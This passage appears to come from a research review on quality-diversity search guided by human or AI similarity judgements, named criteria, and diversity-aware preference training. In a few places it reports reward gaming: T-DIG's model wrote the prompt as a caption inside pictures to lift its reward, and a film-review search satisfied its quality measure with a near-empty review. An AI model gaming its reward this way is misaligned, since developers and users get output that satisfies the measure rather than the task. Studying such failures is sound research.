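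But the score has a smaller role, because it only decides between solutions in the same cell. Under the standard RLHF objective with a weak penalty, a response that scores a tenth of a point higher can displace another almost completely. In an archive, even a large lead has no effect on responses in other cells. When six in ten raters slightly prefer one response and the other four strongly prefer another, the archive keeps both if the map puts them in different cells. If they share a cell, the minority's choice is lost, as it would be under ordinary optimisation.

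This protection also covers kinds of output that should not be kept. If one cell is for medical answers that recommend a useless treatment, the algorithm will search for the highest-scoring answer of that kind and store it. A developer can set a minimum score, but a persuasive wrong answer may still pass it. QD treats all parts of the behaviour space as equally important, which is reasonable for robots of different heights but not for true and false statements.

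### An archive is not a trained model

The search does not retrain the model that generates the outputs. For pictures, Ding and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, which turns an array of random numbers into a picture. QDHF changes only those starting numbers, so it can find only pictures that Stable Diffusion is already able to make. Someone who uses Stable Diffusion in the normal way after the search will get pictures as similar to one another as before.

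The search produces a collection of solutions. In the image task, the archive has 20 by 20 cells, so it can hold up to 400 pictures for one prompt, and a different prompt needs another search. In the maze task, each solution is a policy, a small neural network that steers a robot. The archive can hold up to 2,500 of these policies, but it has no rule for choosing among them.

RLHF produces one policy that can respond immediately to new prompts. An archive suits a designer who wants to look through many good pictures before choosing one, but it cannot respond to a new prompt. To make a chatbot's responses more varied, a developer would have to train it on such archives or include differences between responses in the training objective.

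## What experiments with human-judged diversity found

Ding and colleagues tested QDHF on a simulated robot arm, a maze and image generation. For the arm and the maze, they had a good hand-written measure of diversity, which they hid from the search. They used this measure both to simulate human judgements and to score the results. These two experiments therefore test how well a search can recover a known measure from comparisons, but they can't show whether people's comparisons are consistent enough to produce a useful map.

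### A robot arm and a maze

The arm has ten joints and moves in a plane. The aim is to find a way to reach every point within its range, and a solution scores higher if its joint angles are similar. Each search tried about 100,000 sets of angles. In the maze, the aim is to collect policies that take the robot to different places.

Ding and colleagues compared QDHF with a search that used the true measure, with AURORA (Cully's method for finding features without human help), and with QDHF-Base, the version of QDHF that never updates its map. The table gives average QD scores on a scale from 0 to 100. For AURORA, which was tested with two kinds of data compression, each entry shows the better score.

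| | Arm, all solutions | Arm, final archive | Maze, all solutions | Maze, final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True measure | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| QDHF | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| QDHF-Base | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| AURORA, updated during the search | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 19.4 |
| AURORA, fixed at the start | 38.5 | 14.3 | 35.9 | 22.9 |

The columns for all solutions count every solution a search found, sorted afterwards by the true measure. By this count, QDHF nearly matched the true measure in both tasks. It scored far higher than AURORA on the arm but only two points higher in the maze, where scores typically varied by about two points between runs.

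The final archive, which contains only the solutions each method kept, is closer to what a user would get, because someone who needs QDHF has no true measure for sorting through everything the search found. Counting only these solutions lowered QDHF's score by about a fifth on the arm and nearly half in the maze, because its map sometimes put solutions that were really different in the same cell. In the maze, QDHF's final archive scored slightly below those of QDHF-Base and the fixed version of AURORA, although it covered a little more of the maze. The 200 judgements may be too few to learn the projection for this task, which had about 1,000 weights.

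The table also helps to separate the effect of human judgements from the effect of updating the features during the search. On the arm, both helped. In the maze, judgements collected only at the start gave no advantage over AURORA's fixed features, while updating the features without any judgements raised the score from 35.9 to 40.0. Most of QDHF's gain in the maze may therefore come from updating the features, which doesn't require people.

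Both tasks also suited QDHF. It places solutions by taking weighted sums of existing features, and in both tasks the correct placement was such a sum. The researchers described the arm by the sines and cosines of its accumulated joint angles, which add up to the position of its tip. They described the maze robot by its position at every step, so the weighted sum only had to pick out the last position. Nobody knows whether a weighted sum of a picture's features can represent what people see as different.

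### Fewer judgements and wrong ones

Ding and colleagues varied the number of simulated judgements on the robot arm. With more judgements, the map predicted new ones more accurately and the search reached a higher QD score. A developer could therefore set some judgements aside and check how well the map predicts them before paying for more.

The researchers also reversed some of the answers at random, to imitate careless or biased raters.

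| Answers reversed | All solutions | Final archive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 56.4 |
| 5% | 72.4 | 55.6 |
| 10% | 68.3 | 44.5 |
| 20% | 62.6 | 35.4 |

QDHF did better with a fifth of the answers wrong than QDHF-Base did with all of them right. But its final archive lost more than a third of its score, and results at the two higher levels of noise varied a lot between runs.

Two people who each answered wrongly 20% of the time, independently, would agree on 68% of the questions. Jain and colleagues found a similar level of agreement, 74%, for creative writing. They asked a different question, but their result suggests that the higher noise levels are realistic for such tasks.

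But real disagreement would probably be systematic, as when some people compare pictures by colour and others by subject. Reversing answers at random doesn't test this kind of disagreement.

### More varied pictures from Stable Diffusion

The image generation experiment had no true measure of diversity to recover. DreamSim stood in for the human judges, and quality was measured by the CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches the prompt. The baseline generated 2,000 pictures from random starting numbers and kept the 400 with the highest CLIP scores. Both methods used Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in 2022.

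QDHF produced more varied pictures than the baseline on 100 prompts that each named a single subject. The average DreamSim distance between pictures was 0.517 for QDHF and 0.405 for the baseline, an increase of 28%. The extra variety did not lower the average CLIP score, which estimates how well pictures match their prompts (68.5 for QDHF and 67.6 for the baseline).

The distance measure favours QDHF, because DreamSim both guided the search and measured its success. If DreamSim exaggerates a difference that people barely notice, the search will produce that difference and score higher for it. Ding and colleagues found a possible failure of this kind for the prompt "an image of urban downtown". QDHF produced day and night scenes that otherwise looked much alike, probably because DreamSim was poor at measuring differences between cityscapes.

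The baseline was also weak. It kept the 400 pictures with the highest CLIP scores out of 2,000 random ones, which does nothing to preserve variety. Sorting the same 2,000 pictures into the learned grid and keeping the best in each cell would have shown how much of the gain came from searching and how much from choosing a varied set. The researchers also drew the baseline's starting numbers evenly between 0 and 1. Diffusion models normally start with numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, about half of them negative, so ordinary use of Stable Diffusion might have given more varied pictures than this baseline.

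A second baseline tried to increase variety by drawing 100 random starting arrays for each new picture and using the one farthest from the previous picture's array. Its average distance was 0.412, hardly better than the first baseline's. The two baselines barely differed because each array contains 16,384 numbers, and random arrays of that size are all almost equally far apart. The farthest of 100 is only about 1% farther away than average. Ding and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that the image model itself has a strong tendency towards similar pictures.

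Stable Diffusion 2.1 had not gone through RLHF, so the experiment shows that a search can get more variety from an ordinary image model. It does not show that a search can recover variety that preference training has removed.

### What people thought of the pictures

The human evaluation is the only evidence in the image experiment that doesn't depend on DreamSim. For each of the 100 prompts, 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, compared a grid of 16 pictures from QDHF with a grid of 16 from the baseline, without knowing which method had produced which.

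| | QDHF | Baseline | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which set do you prefer? | 58.4% | 31.9% | 9.7% |
| Which set is more diverse? | 66.7% | 24.8% | 8.6% |

In a smaller study of six prompts and 46 participants, reported in an earlier version of the paper, Ding and colleagues found a similar preference for QDHF, at 55.1% to 26.4%. Those participants noticed the difference in variety more clearly, by 75.7% to 8.7%. Participants in the later study earned one US cent per evaluation, and hurried answers may have brought its results closer to an even split, though the prompts also changed.

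The choice of pictures may have affected both results. In the published examples, the baseline's grid shows its 16 pictures with the highest CLIP scores, while QDHF's shows 16 spread evenly across its archive. If raters saw grids chosen this way, the selection alone would have made QDHF's pictures look more varied. The question about diversity was also vague, since one rater might look for different backgrounds and another for different artistic styles. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) argues that a systematic evaluation must specify which attribute should vary.

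Still, the preference result matters because people chose the more varied set without being told to value variety. They didn't always choose it, though. For the prompt "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars", most raters found QDHF's pictures more varied, but more than half preferred the baseline's. Participants' comments suggested that people sometimes like pictures that concentrate on the main subject.

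### Two objects in one picture

Image models of this generation often mixed up which attributes belonged to which object. When asked for a brown car and a red clock, Stable Diffusion tended to make the car red too. Ding and colleagues expected a more varied set of pictures to contain a correct one more often, so they tested another 100 prompts of this type. They asked people which of two sets of nine pictures followed the prompt more accurately. People chose QDHF's set in 52.8% of the evaluations and the baseline's in 40.6%.

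This result supports the argument that variety helps exploration, and it depends less on taste than the preference result does. But people only compared the two sets, so the percentages don't show how often either one contained a correct picture.

The CLIP scores were almost the same, at 71.8 for QDHF and 71.6 for the baseline, even though people saw a difference in accuracy. Ding and colleagues also found that pictures with swapped or leaking colours could get high CLIP scores. The search can therefore produce a correct picture that the score doesn't distinguish from wrong ones, and may replace it with a wrong one that scores higher in the same cell. A person would have to look through the set and choose.

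### Four walking robots

Wang and colleagues tested DivHF on four simulated robots: a two-legged cheetah, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. They wanted many different gaits, so that a robot with a damaged leg could switch to one that relies less on that leg. The true measure of diversity was the share of time each foot spends on the ground. A program again supplied the judgements.

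DivHF's map correctly ranked the three pairs among three recordings of a robot's movements by similarity 56% of the time for the cheetah, 66% for the walker, 72% for the ant and 31% for the humanoid. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time. The table shows the QD scores, in thousands, of searches that used the learned maps. The autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress the recordings without using any judgements.

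| | Autoencoder | QDHF's loss | DivHF | True measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 749 | 784 | 853 | 2,550 |
| Walker | 210 | 372 | 354 | 700 |
| Ant | 26 | 266 | 279 | 797 |
| Humanoid | 289 | 212 | 350 | 725 |

DivHF did better than the autoencoder on all four robots, which is good evidence that the judgements were useful. But a search that used the true measure scored about two to three times as high as DivHF.

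Wang and colleagues conclude that DivHF performs better than QDHF. DivHF scored higher on three robots, though by less than 10% on two of them, and QDHF scored higher on the walker. However, the experiment compared only the two methods' loss functions, because its version of QDHF was DivHF's own network trained with QDHF's loss. This version had no linear projection and did not update its map during the search, although updating had made a large difference in QDHF's own tests.

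Predicting judgements well did not always lead to a better search. For the cheetah, a simpler variant of DivHF ordered only 35% of the pairs correctly, but its search scored 1,368 thousand, compared with 853 thousand for the full method. Variants of DivHF or QDHF's loss beat the full method on three of the four robots, although the full method had the best average rank. So accuracy on new judgements may be a less reliable guide in harder tasks than on QDHF's robot arm, where it closely tracked the QD score.

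The number of judgements needed is a practical obstacle. Answering 25,000 questions, each about a set of three recordings, would take one person about 35 hours at five seconds per question. Accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues used only 10,000 questions, and they list the large number required as a limitation of the method.

### A later test of QDHF

Few independent tests of either method seem to have appeared by late 2026. The closest to a replication is in *Uncovering the Generative Landscape of Diffusion Models* (2026), where Janmohamed, Correia and colleagues compared their own method with several others, including QDHF. They used a newer image model, SDXL-Turbo, and 36 prompts, and each archive could hold 64 pictures. The similarity judgements again came from DreamSim, and no people rated the results.

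| | QDHF | Janmohamed and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures kept, out of 64 | 48.8 | 62.7 |
| Total score for matching the prompt | 16.1 | 20.8 |
| Average distance between pictures | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| FID (lower is better) | 122.2 | 81.9 |

The difference in total score comes almost entirely from the number of pictures, since the average score per picture is about 0.33 for both methods. The difference in variety is large. Janmohamed and colleagues suggest that QDHF loses too much information when it reduces each picture to two coordinates. Their method keeps all 768 numbers that DreamSim produces for a picture. It judges each picture by its distance from similar pictures that score higher, and doesn't use a grid.

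But the table measures distance using DreamSim's numbers. The other method searched directly in the space used to measure success, while QDHF had to infer that space from comparisons. QDHF also used the other method's technique for altering pictures instead of its own. The result shows that someone who already has a good measure of similarity, such as DreamSim, probably shouldn't compress it to two coordinates. It is weaker evidence about tasks where only comparisons are available.

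More worryingly for QDHF, random sampling did better on FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which compares a group of generated pictures with a group of real photographs. Random sampling scored 100.1 and QDHF scored 122.2, where lower is better. Janmohamed and colleagues picked the random pictures with the same selection rule as their own method, which favours both variety and a good match to the prompt. Much of the benefit of a QD search may therefore come from generating many pictures and choosing among them well. FID is a rough guide here, because it combines quality and variety in one number and some prompts asked for paintings or sketches instead of photographs.

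Janmohamed and colleagues also show how failures can inflate a diversity score. Their method rejects any picture whose match to the prompt falls below a minimum. Without this rule, the average distance between pictures rose from 0.47 to 0.67, but the archive filled with poor matches, such as an old man with a walking stick for "knight holding a long sword".

### Other ways to find a behaviour space

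*Quality-Diversity with Limited Resources* (2024), from the group behind DivHF, lists human feedback as one of three sources of a behaviour space, alongside experts and unsupervised learning. Later QD papers have often tried to do without both experts and human judges. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) learns the space without supervision, as AURORA does, and *AutoQD* (2025) discovers behaviours automatically. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) samples many possible descriptions of behaviour because choosing good ones by hand requires an expert.

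*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) asks people which behaviour they prefer and adds the resulting reward to a separate reward for diversity. Giving the preference reward more weight generally makes the robot's skills fit people's wishes better but vary less.

For images, existing measures of difference can replace new human judgements. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) uses these measures to adjust a diffusion model's starting noise. In a user study with 80 prompts and ten responses per comparison, people chose its sets of images as more varied more often than those of the other methods on all three image models tested.

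*T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to putting human similarity judgements into a training objective. It trains a language model to turn one prompt into several, which an unchanged image model uses to make pictures. The reward comes from a measure, trained on human judgements, of how similar two pictures are in a stated respect, such as lighting or pose. Unlike an archive, the trained model can respond to new prompts.

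T-DIG also had a much stronger human evaluation than QDHF. Khanuja and colleagues collected 405 requests for variation from 58 participants using the system, then asked other people to rate the resulting sets of four pictures. Across four image models, raters gave T-DIG 7.4 to 8.3 out of 10 for the requested variety, compared with 2.4 to 3.9 for ordinary sampling. The same language model without the special training scored 5.6 to 6.9, so more than half of the improvement came from asking a language model to vary the prompt.

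Training on the learned measure of variety alone raised it from 0.33 to 0.62, but the pictures stopped following the prompt, and their score for matching it fell from 0.87 to 0.23. After the researchers added penalties for poor matches and long prompts, the language model raised its reward by having the prompt written as a caption inside the picture. A further penalty, based on a model of human preferences, restored the pictures' quality with little loss of variety. A learned measure of diversity can therefore be exploited in the same way as a learned measure of quality.

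## Whether similarity judgements or named criteria should define the behaviours

T-DIG's measure compares two pictures in a stated respect, such as lighting or pose. Ding and colleagues ask people which of two items is more like a third without specifying a respect, so each person must decide what counts. This works if people mostly agree on which differences count and users care about those differences. The main alternative is to name the differences in advance and have a language model place each output on scales such as happy to tragic.

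### A red car, a red apple and a blue car

Suppose the first picture shows a red car, the second a red apple and the third a blue car. Most people would probably say that the blue car is more like the red one, because both are cars. Someone choosing pictures for a red poster would pick the apple, and neither answer would be wrong.

Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, argued that calling any two things similar means little until someone says in what respect. In his example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about where each bag is going and who owns it.

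Counting shared properties doesn't settle which things are most alike. If every possible group of things counts as a property, then among $n$ things each pair shares exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties. Given pictures of a red car, a blue car and an apple, the red car shares two properties with the blue car and two with the apple. Someone has to decide which properties matter more, and that depends on the purpose of the comparison.

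Judges answering the triplet question therefore also choose which respect to compare the items in, without stating it. If most judges go by the kind of object, training gives kind more weight on the map than colour. The archive then keeps cars and apples in separate cells, while a red car and a blue car compete for the same one. That suits someone who wants pictures of many objects, but doesn't help a car designer who wants to see one model in many colours.

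People who compare the same sort of pictures for the same purpose may well judge their similarity in the same respect, and a developer can state that purpose in the instructions. Goodman's argument therefore does not show that people's answers are arbitrary.

### The same pair, judged two ways

People's answers can also change with the wording of the question. The psychologist Amos Tversky tested this with pairs of countries in *Features of Similarity* (1977). Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Other students rated a pair as more similar when asked how similar the less prominent country was to the more prominent one than when asked the reverse. Tversky argued that people focus on the subject of the comparison, so its distinctive features lower the rating most, and that a prominent country has more of them.

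A map has only one distance between two points, so it can't represent this effect. The problem is probably small for QDHF, because its question compares both options with the same reference item, and Tversky considered symmetry a useful approximation in many settings.

Another of his results matters more for DivHF, which asks for the most similar pair and the most different pair and treats the answers as opposite ends of one scale. Tversky asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and another group which was more different. Given West and East Germany or Ceylon and Nepal, 67% of the first group chose the Germanys as more similar, and 70% of the second group chose them as more different. People seem to give shared features more weight when they look for similarity, so a pair they know a lot about can be chosen for both questions. Still, the two judgements were nearly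 opposite for most pairs, with a correlation of −0.98 between ratings of similarity and difference across 21 pairs of countries.

The other options on display can matter too. When Tversky asked which country was most like Austria, the choices changed with the third option:

| | Sweden | Hungary | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third option is Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Third option is Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

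Tversky thought that including Norway made people see a Scandinavian group that excludes Austria. A simpler explanation is that some people who would have chosen Sweden chose Norway instead. Together, the two countries got 40% of the choices, not far below the 49% that Sweden got when Norway wasn't an option.

Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the experiments with larger samples and also had people rank the options. A ranking shows whether people place Sweden ahead of Hungary even when they put Norway first. They reproduced Tversky's effect at an average of 4.75 percentage points, but found no sign of it after ruling out vote-splitting. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, a record of attempts to replicate Tversky's paper, puts the remaining effect at 0.41 points, which is not statistically significant. An earlier ranking experiment with geometric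 shapes found a small effect, 55% where chance would give 50%. Context is therefore a fairly weak objection to QDHF, whose question has only two options, so no third can split the vote.

### Who judges, and what they notice

The judges may not share the purpose of the people who will use the outputs. A crowdworker with hundreds of triplets to judge will probably compare stories by whatever feature is quickest to notice. A novelist might compare the same stories by the narrator's attitude to the hero, which takes longer to work out. If a developer pools their answers, the map will mostly reflect whichever group answered more questions.

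Two learned axes are enough for the car example. With colour on one axis and kind of object on the other, the red car is equally far from the apple and the blue car, and those two are farther from each other. But pictures also differ in setting, drawing style and mood. Which differences the two axes capture depends largely on how often the judges relied on each one.

People answering the triplet question also don't have to consider whether a difference matters. Two answers to a medical question can give the same advice but look very different because one has headings and bullet points. A map based on quick judgements would probably separate them. It would probably also put two recipes that look almost identical in one cell, even if only one contains peanuts, and the search would keep only the higher-scoring recipe.

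NoveltyBench's definition comes closer to what users need, because it depends on whether someone who has seen one response would benefit from seeing the other. A developer could ask people that question instead, but would have to tell them who the user is and what that user wants. A smaller change is to ask which of two stories has a *plot* more like that of a reference story. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that this would help, since language models given a definition of the relevant difference matched people's judgements better than general similarity measures did. However, someone must first identify plot as a relevant difference.

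### Differences that people cannot name

The argument for similarity judgements is that people are often bad at naming what they notice. A reader may see at once that two stories have the same feel but be unable to say why.

Tversky's experiment with 12 vehicles, from an airplane to a sled, gives a rough idea of how much people leave out when they list features. One group of 48 students rated the similarity of all 66 pairs. Another 40 students had 70 seconds per vehicle to list its characteristic features. Predictions from the lists correlated 0.87 with the ratings, once Tversky took into account how many students had mentioned each feature. Using features he derived from the ratings themselves raised the correlation to 0.94. He noted that people may mention a feature because it is easy to label, even if it hardly affects similarity, and may leave out one that affects it a lot.

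The derived features had an unfair advantage in reaching 0.94, because they were fitted to the same ratings they had to predict. So for vehicles, the named features predicted the ratings well and left little for unnamed features to explain.

Named criteria may capture much less of the variation between chatbot responses. The 15 named dimensions that Wojtowicz and colleagues found captured about 6% of it, compared with 14% to 17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines. The best 15 dimensions that a computer could pick without having to name them would have captured roughly 40%. However, these figures measure variation in embeddings, which includes differences of topic and wording that may not matter to anyone.

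### Placing texts on named axes

Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Through AI Feedback*, took the other route. Their method, QDAIF, shares three authors with QDHF and uses the same kind of archive, but a language model writes the texts, scores their quality and decides which cell each one belongs in. For stories about a spy and a politician, on an axis from romance to horror, it works like this:

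1. Show a language model three hand-written examples and have it write some first stories.
2. Pick a stored story at random, put it into a prompt with other examples, and have the model write a new one.
3. Ask a second model whether the result is a good story about a spy and a politician. The quality score depends on how probable "yes" is compared with "no".
4. Ask the second model whether the story is romance or horror, and use the probabilities of the two answers to place it on the axis.
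5. Store or discard the story by the same rule as in MAP-Elites.

Equal steps in the model's probabilities did not match equal changes in how the texts read, so the researchers made the cells narrower towards both ends of the axis. The search does not require human judgements or training a map, and anyone can understand what the axes mean.

Bradley and colleagues tested the method on opinions about eating vegetables, which ranged from negative to positive, and on the spy stories, sorted by genre, by happy or tragic ending, or by both genre and ending. Over 2,000 steps, QDAIF got significantly higher QD scores than all four simpler methods. One of these, which searched only for quality, did not significantly beat sampling repeatedly from a fixed prompt.

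In those tests, the same AI feedback guided the search and measured its success. The methods scored much closer together in the human evaluation. Six co-authors or colleagues read five texts from each of 28 runs without knowing which method had produced them, and two people rated each text. The human QD score below combines their quality ratings with the number of categories they recognised in a set.

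| | Human QD score | Average quality, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| QDAIF | 0.77 | 3.9 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| Fixed examples in shuffled order | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| Search for quality alone | 0.65 | 3.5 |
| Random search | 0.61 | 3.3 |

Each row is based on only 15 texts. The researchers also chose texts spread along the axis for every method, which hides much of the benefit of filling more cells. So the table doesn't show that QDAIF failed, but it does little to support the large advantage in the automatic scores.

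The evaluation is better evidence that a model can place texts where people would. Two people put a text in the same category 73% of the time, and the model agreed with a person equally often. When both people agreed, the model matched them 82% of the time, or 95% for texts they had not called neutral. But the axes were easy ones, with a clear word for each end.

For poems, the researchers used GPT-4 and an archive with a cell for each combination of five forms, such as haiku and limerick, and five moods. QDAIF scored 130 out of 250, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without any guidance. It still missed some cells, including limericks, until the researchers told the model which form and mood to aim for. Asking GPT-4 for a good poem in a randomly chosen form and mood did about as well as this improved search. Once someone has named the cells, a capable model can often fill them on request.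 The search had a clearer advantage with an older version of GPT-4, and it lets a poem develop ideas from an earlier one.

QDAIF's quality score mostly rose with human ratings, but not for texts it scored above 0.995 out of 1, which is a common weakness of learned rewards. An early version failed more obviously. Aleph Alpha's *Quality Diversity through AI Feedback* describes a search for reviews of the film *Die Hard* that measured quality by similarity to the phrase "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'". One result was "This is review for the movie Die Hard."

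The method also ignores differences that nobody has named. A search along the axis from romance to horror does not encourage variety between first-person and third-person narration. When Bradley and colleagues used an axis for whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interact. They suggest having a language model propose more axes, so that a developer is less likely to overlook something obvious.

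### Several scores can add up to one

Developers can also build named criteria into the reward. In fine-grained RLHF, people label kinds of error in parts of a response, and a separate reward model learns to detect each kind. An irrelevant sentence then lowers the reward at that sentence, which gives the policy more precise feedback than a single score for the whole response. Multi-objective RLHF keeps separate scores for goals that can conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

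To train one policy, developers usually combine the scores into a weighted sum, as they do with rubrics. Once the weights are fixed, the sum is a single score again, and maximising it concentrates the outputs as before. Take three stories with separate scores for humour and suspense:

| | Humour | Suspense | Equal weights | 80% humour | 80% suspense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
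| Comic thriller | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Thriller | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.82 |

The best policy writes the comic thriller about 99% of the time if the weights are equal, $\beta$ is 0.01 and the reference model writes all three equally often. Judging humour and suspense separately has made the reward more informative without making the outputs more varied.

Training one policy for each set of weights would preserve all three stories. Since that is expensive, a method called *rewarded soups* trains one model per criterion from the same starting point and then averages their parameters:

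$$\theta = \sum_k \lambda_k \theta_k, \qquad \sum_k \lambda_k = 1.$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the parameters of the model trained on criterion $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is that model's share of the mixture. Two training runs, one for humour and one for suspense, then give a range of models between them. The formula doesn't guarantee that the averaged models work well, but this is plausible when the trained models started from the same parameters and have not moved far apart.

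Changing the weights can still miss good compromises. If the comic thriller scored 0.5 on both criteria, it would lose under every weighting, because either the comedy or the thriller would have a weighted score of at least 0.55. Yet neither beats it on both criteria. An archive with humour and suspense as its axes would keep all three.

Adjustable weights also give users steerability rather than variety within a prompt, since ten stories written at one setting may still be alike.

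### What people say they want and what they reward

Before naming criteria, a developer has to find out which ones matter. One way is to work backwards from choices people have already made. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had a language model read pairs of responses and mark which one showed more of a given trait, such as confidence or politeness. They then compared these marks with people's preferences. Their measure of a trait's *strength* is

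$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance},$$

where relevance is the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the responses, and $\kappa$ is the agreement between the marks and people's choices beyond what chance would produce. If a trait distinguishes half the pairs and people choose the response with more of it 60% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.2 and the strength is 0.1.

In data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, the traits most strongly correlated with users' choices were structured formatting, with a strength of 0.17, and verbosity, at 0.16. Factual correctness was lower, at 0.11. In MultiPref, verbosity had a strength of 0.37 among non-experts and 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, so the criteria that researchers recover depend partly on who judges. Findeis and colleagues point out that these are only correlations. People may have chosen longer responses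 because those responses contained more information.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM to compare what 1,396 people said mattered to them with how they rated 29,347 responses. The survey covered seven attributes that the researchers could compare with the ratings, such as being factual, creative or safe. It did not cover length, which had the strongest link with ratings of all the features they measured. Among responses to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher out of 100, compared with 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt.

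People who said an attribute was especially important to them did not, on average, favour responses that scored higher on a simple text measure of it, such as a count of numbers and capitalised words for factual content. But they did give higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong on the attribute. So people's stated priorities had some connection with their ratings, and the text measures probably didn't capture well what people meant by words like "factual". An archive could have the same problem, because an axis labelled "informative" is useful only if the judge's placement of texts on it roughly matches what users mean by the word.

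Participants who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight when rating responses in others, whereas their ranking of the seven attributes did not reliably predict the weight they gave length. This is a reason to prefer axes that people can request and a program can measure, such as short to detailed. However, using people's written feedback improved predictions of their choices by only 0.13 percentage points, from a baseline of 65.8%, while a better model of everyone's pooled ratings improved them by 1.11 points.

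Both studies concern what makes people rate a response highly. A criterion can matter a great deal for quality and still be a poor way to vary responses. For example, users want factual answers, and few would want false ones offered as an alternative.

### Letting a model judge novelty

Some systems from 2026 have neither a learned map with fixed cells nor named axes. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) recommends companies to buy, customers to approach, or papers and books to read, with a written reason for each. For every new recommendation, the system retrieves the three most similar ones from its archive. A language model reads all four, along with a profile of the person who will decide, and judges whether the new one is novel. If it is, the system stores it. Otherwise, it has to beat its nearest neighbour in a comparison that doesn't reveal which of the two is new.

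This partly answers Goodman, because the profile specifies whose purposes matter. A reason that is new to one buyer may be obvious to another. But the judge still chooses the respect in which something is new, and that choice may change between comparisons.

Ishida and colleagues report that QD-Rec had the highest average quality and built the largest archive in most settings. Archive size is weak evidence of variety, since a judge that readily labels things novel will fill the archive faster. They also mention a 2026 replication of Picbreeder that used vision-language models in place of people. In the original system, people guided the evolution of pictures by choosing among them.

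### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | Question asked | Main cost | What is learned | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity judgements (QDHF) | Which of two items is more like a third? | 200 to 10,000 judgements per task in its tests | A map of differences, often without names | Separates outputs by what is easy to notice |
| Named axes (QDAIF) | Is this text romance or horror? | Several model calls for each new text | Nothing new; the model applies its existing sense of the words | Ignores every difference nobody named |
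| Several weighted scores | How good is this response on each criterion? | Labels for each criterion, and several training runs | One reward model per criterion | Fixed weights turn the scores back into one |
| Criteria recovered from choices | Which response is better? | Existing preference data, plus model calls to mark traits | Which traits go with being preferred | Mistakes a correlated trait for the reason |
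| Novelty judged by a model (QD-Rec) | Is this new compared with its nearest neighbours? | One or two extra model calls for each candidate | No fixed axes, only a growing archive | The standard for "new" is unclear and may shift |

Researchers could compare similarity judgements with named axes by testing both on the same outputs. They would collect people's answers to triplets, have a model place the outputs on named axes, and check how well those positions predict answers to new triplets. Tversky's vehicle experiment was a small version of this test, and the named features predicted people's similarity judgements fairly well. If a map learned from the triplet answers predicted much better than the named axes on stories or advice, people would be relying on differences that the axes don't capture. Researchers would still have to ask users whether they want to choose between outputs that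 differ in those ways, because better prediction only shows that people notice the differences.

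## Training language models to keep several good answers

An archive has no responses to a new prompt, whether similarity judgements or named criteria define its cells, so a chatbot's variety must come from the policy or from the way a user asks. Developers have tried changing the response pairs used for training, the reward, the training objective and the prompt. Each method needs a way to tell whether two responses differ, and few rely on people to judge this.

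### Preferring the unusual response

When a reward model has scored several responses to a prompt, developers usually train DPO on the best against the worst. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept the DPO loss and changed only the choice of pair. Their method, DivPO, does the following for each prompt:

1. Sample many responses from the model and score them with a reward model.
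2. Put the responses near the top of the range of scores in one pool and those near the bottom in another.
3. Take the most unusual response in the top pool as the preferred one and the most common response in the bottom pool as the rejected one.

The parameter $\rho$ sets the size of the pools. If scores run from 0 to 10 and $\rho$ is 30%, the top pool holds every answer scoring 7 or more and the bottom pool every answer scoring 3 or less. Ordinary DPO would pair the answer scoring 10 with the one scoring 0, whereas DivPO might pair an unusual answer scoring 7 with a common one scoring 3. DivPO is the same as ordinary DPO when $\rho$ is zero.

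Lanchantin and colleagues tried three definitions of "unusual", none of which involved a person: low probability under the model, rare words, and the judgment of a larger language model.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to invent a person by giving a first name, a city of birth and an occupation in a fixed format. Before training, it chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. The researchers had each trained model invent 10,000 people, then calculated the number of distinct names, cities and occupations as a share of the correctly formatted answers. The original model averaged 24.1%.

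| | Pairs collected once, before training | Fresh pairs at every step |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.4% | 8.5% |
| DivPO, favouring rare words | 45.0% | 54.1% |

The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the difference in percentage points between the two figures on the right. DivPO produced more than six times as much variety. Fresh pairs made DPO's result worse because a model that has become repetitive then learns from its own repetitive answers. They improved DivPO's result because the model was learning from answers that had become more varied.

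This was an easy test for DivPO, though, because the researchers trained and tested the model on the same single prompt and measured exactly what the training had favoured.

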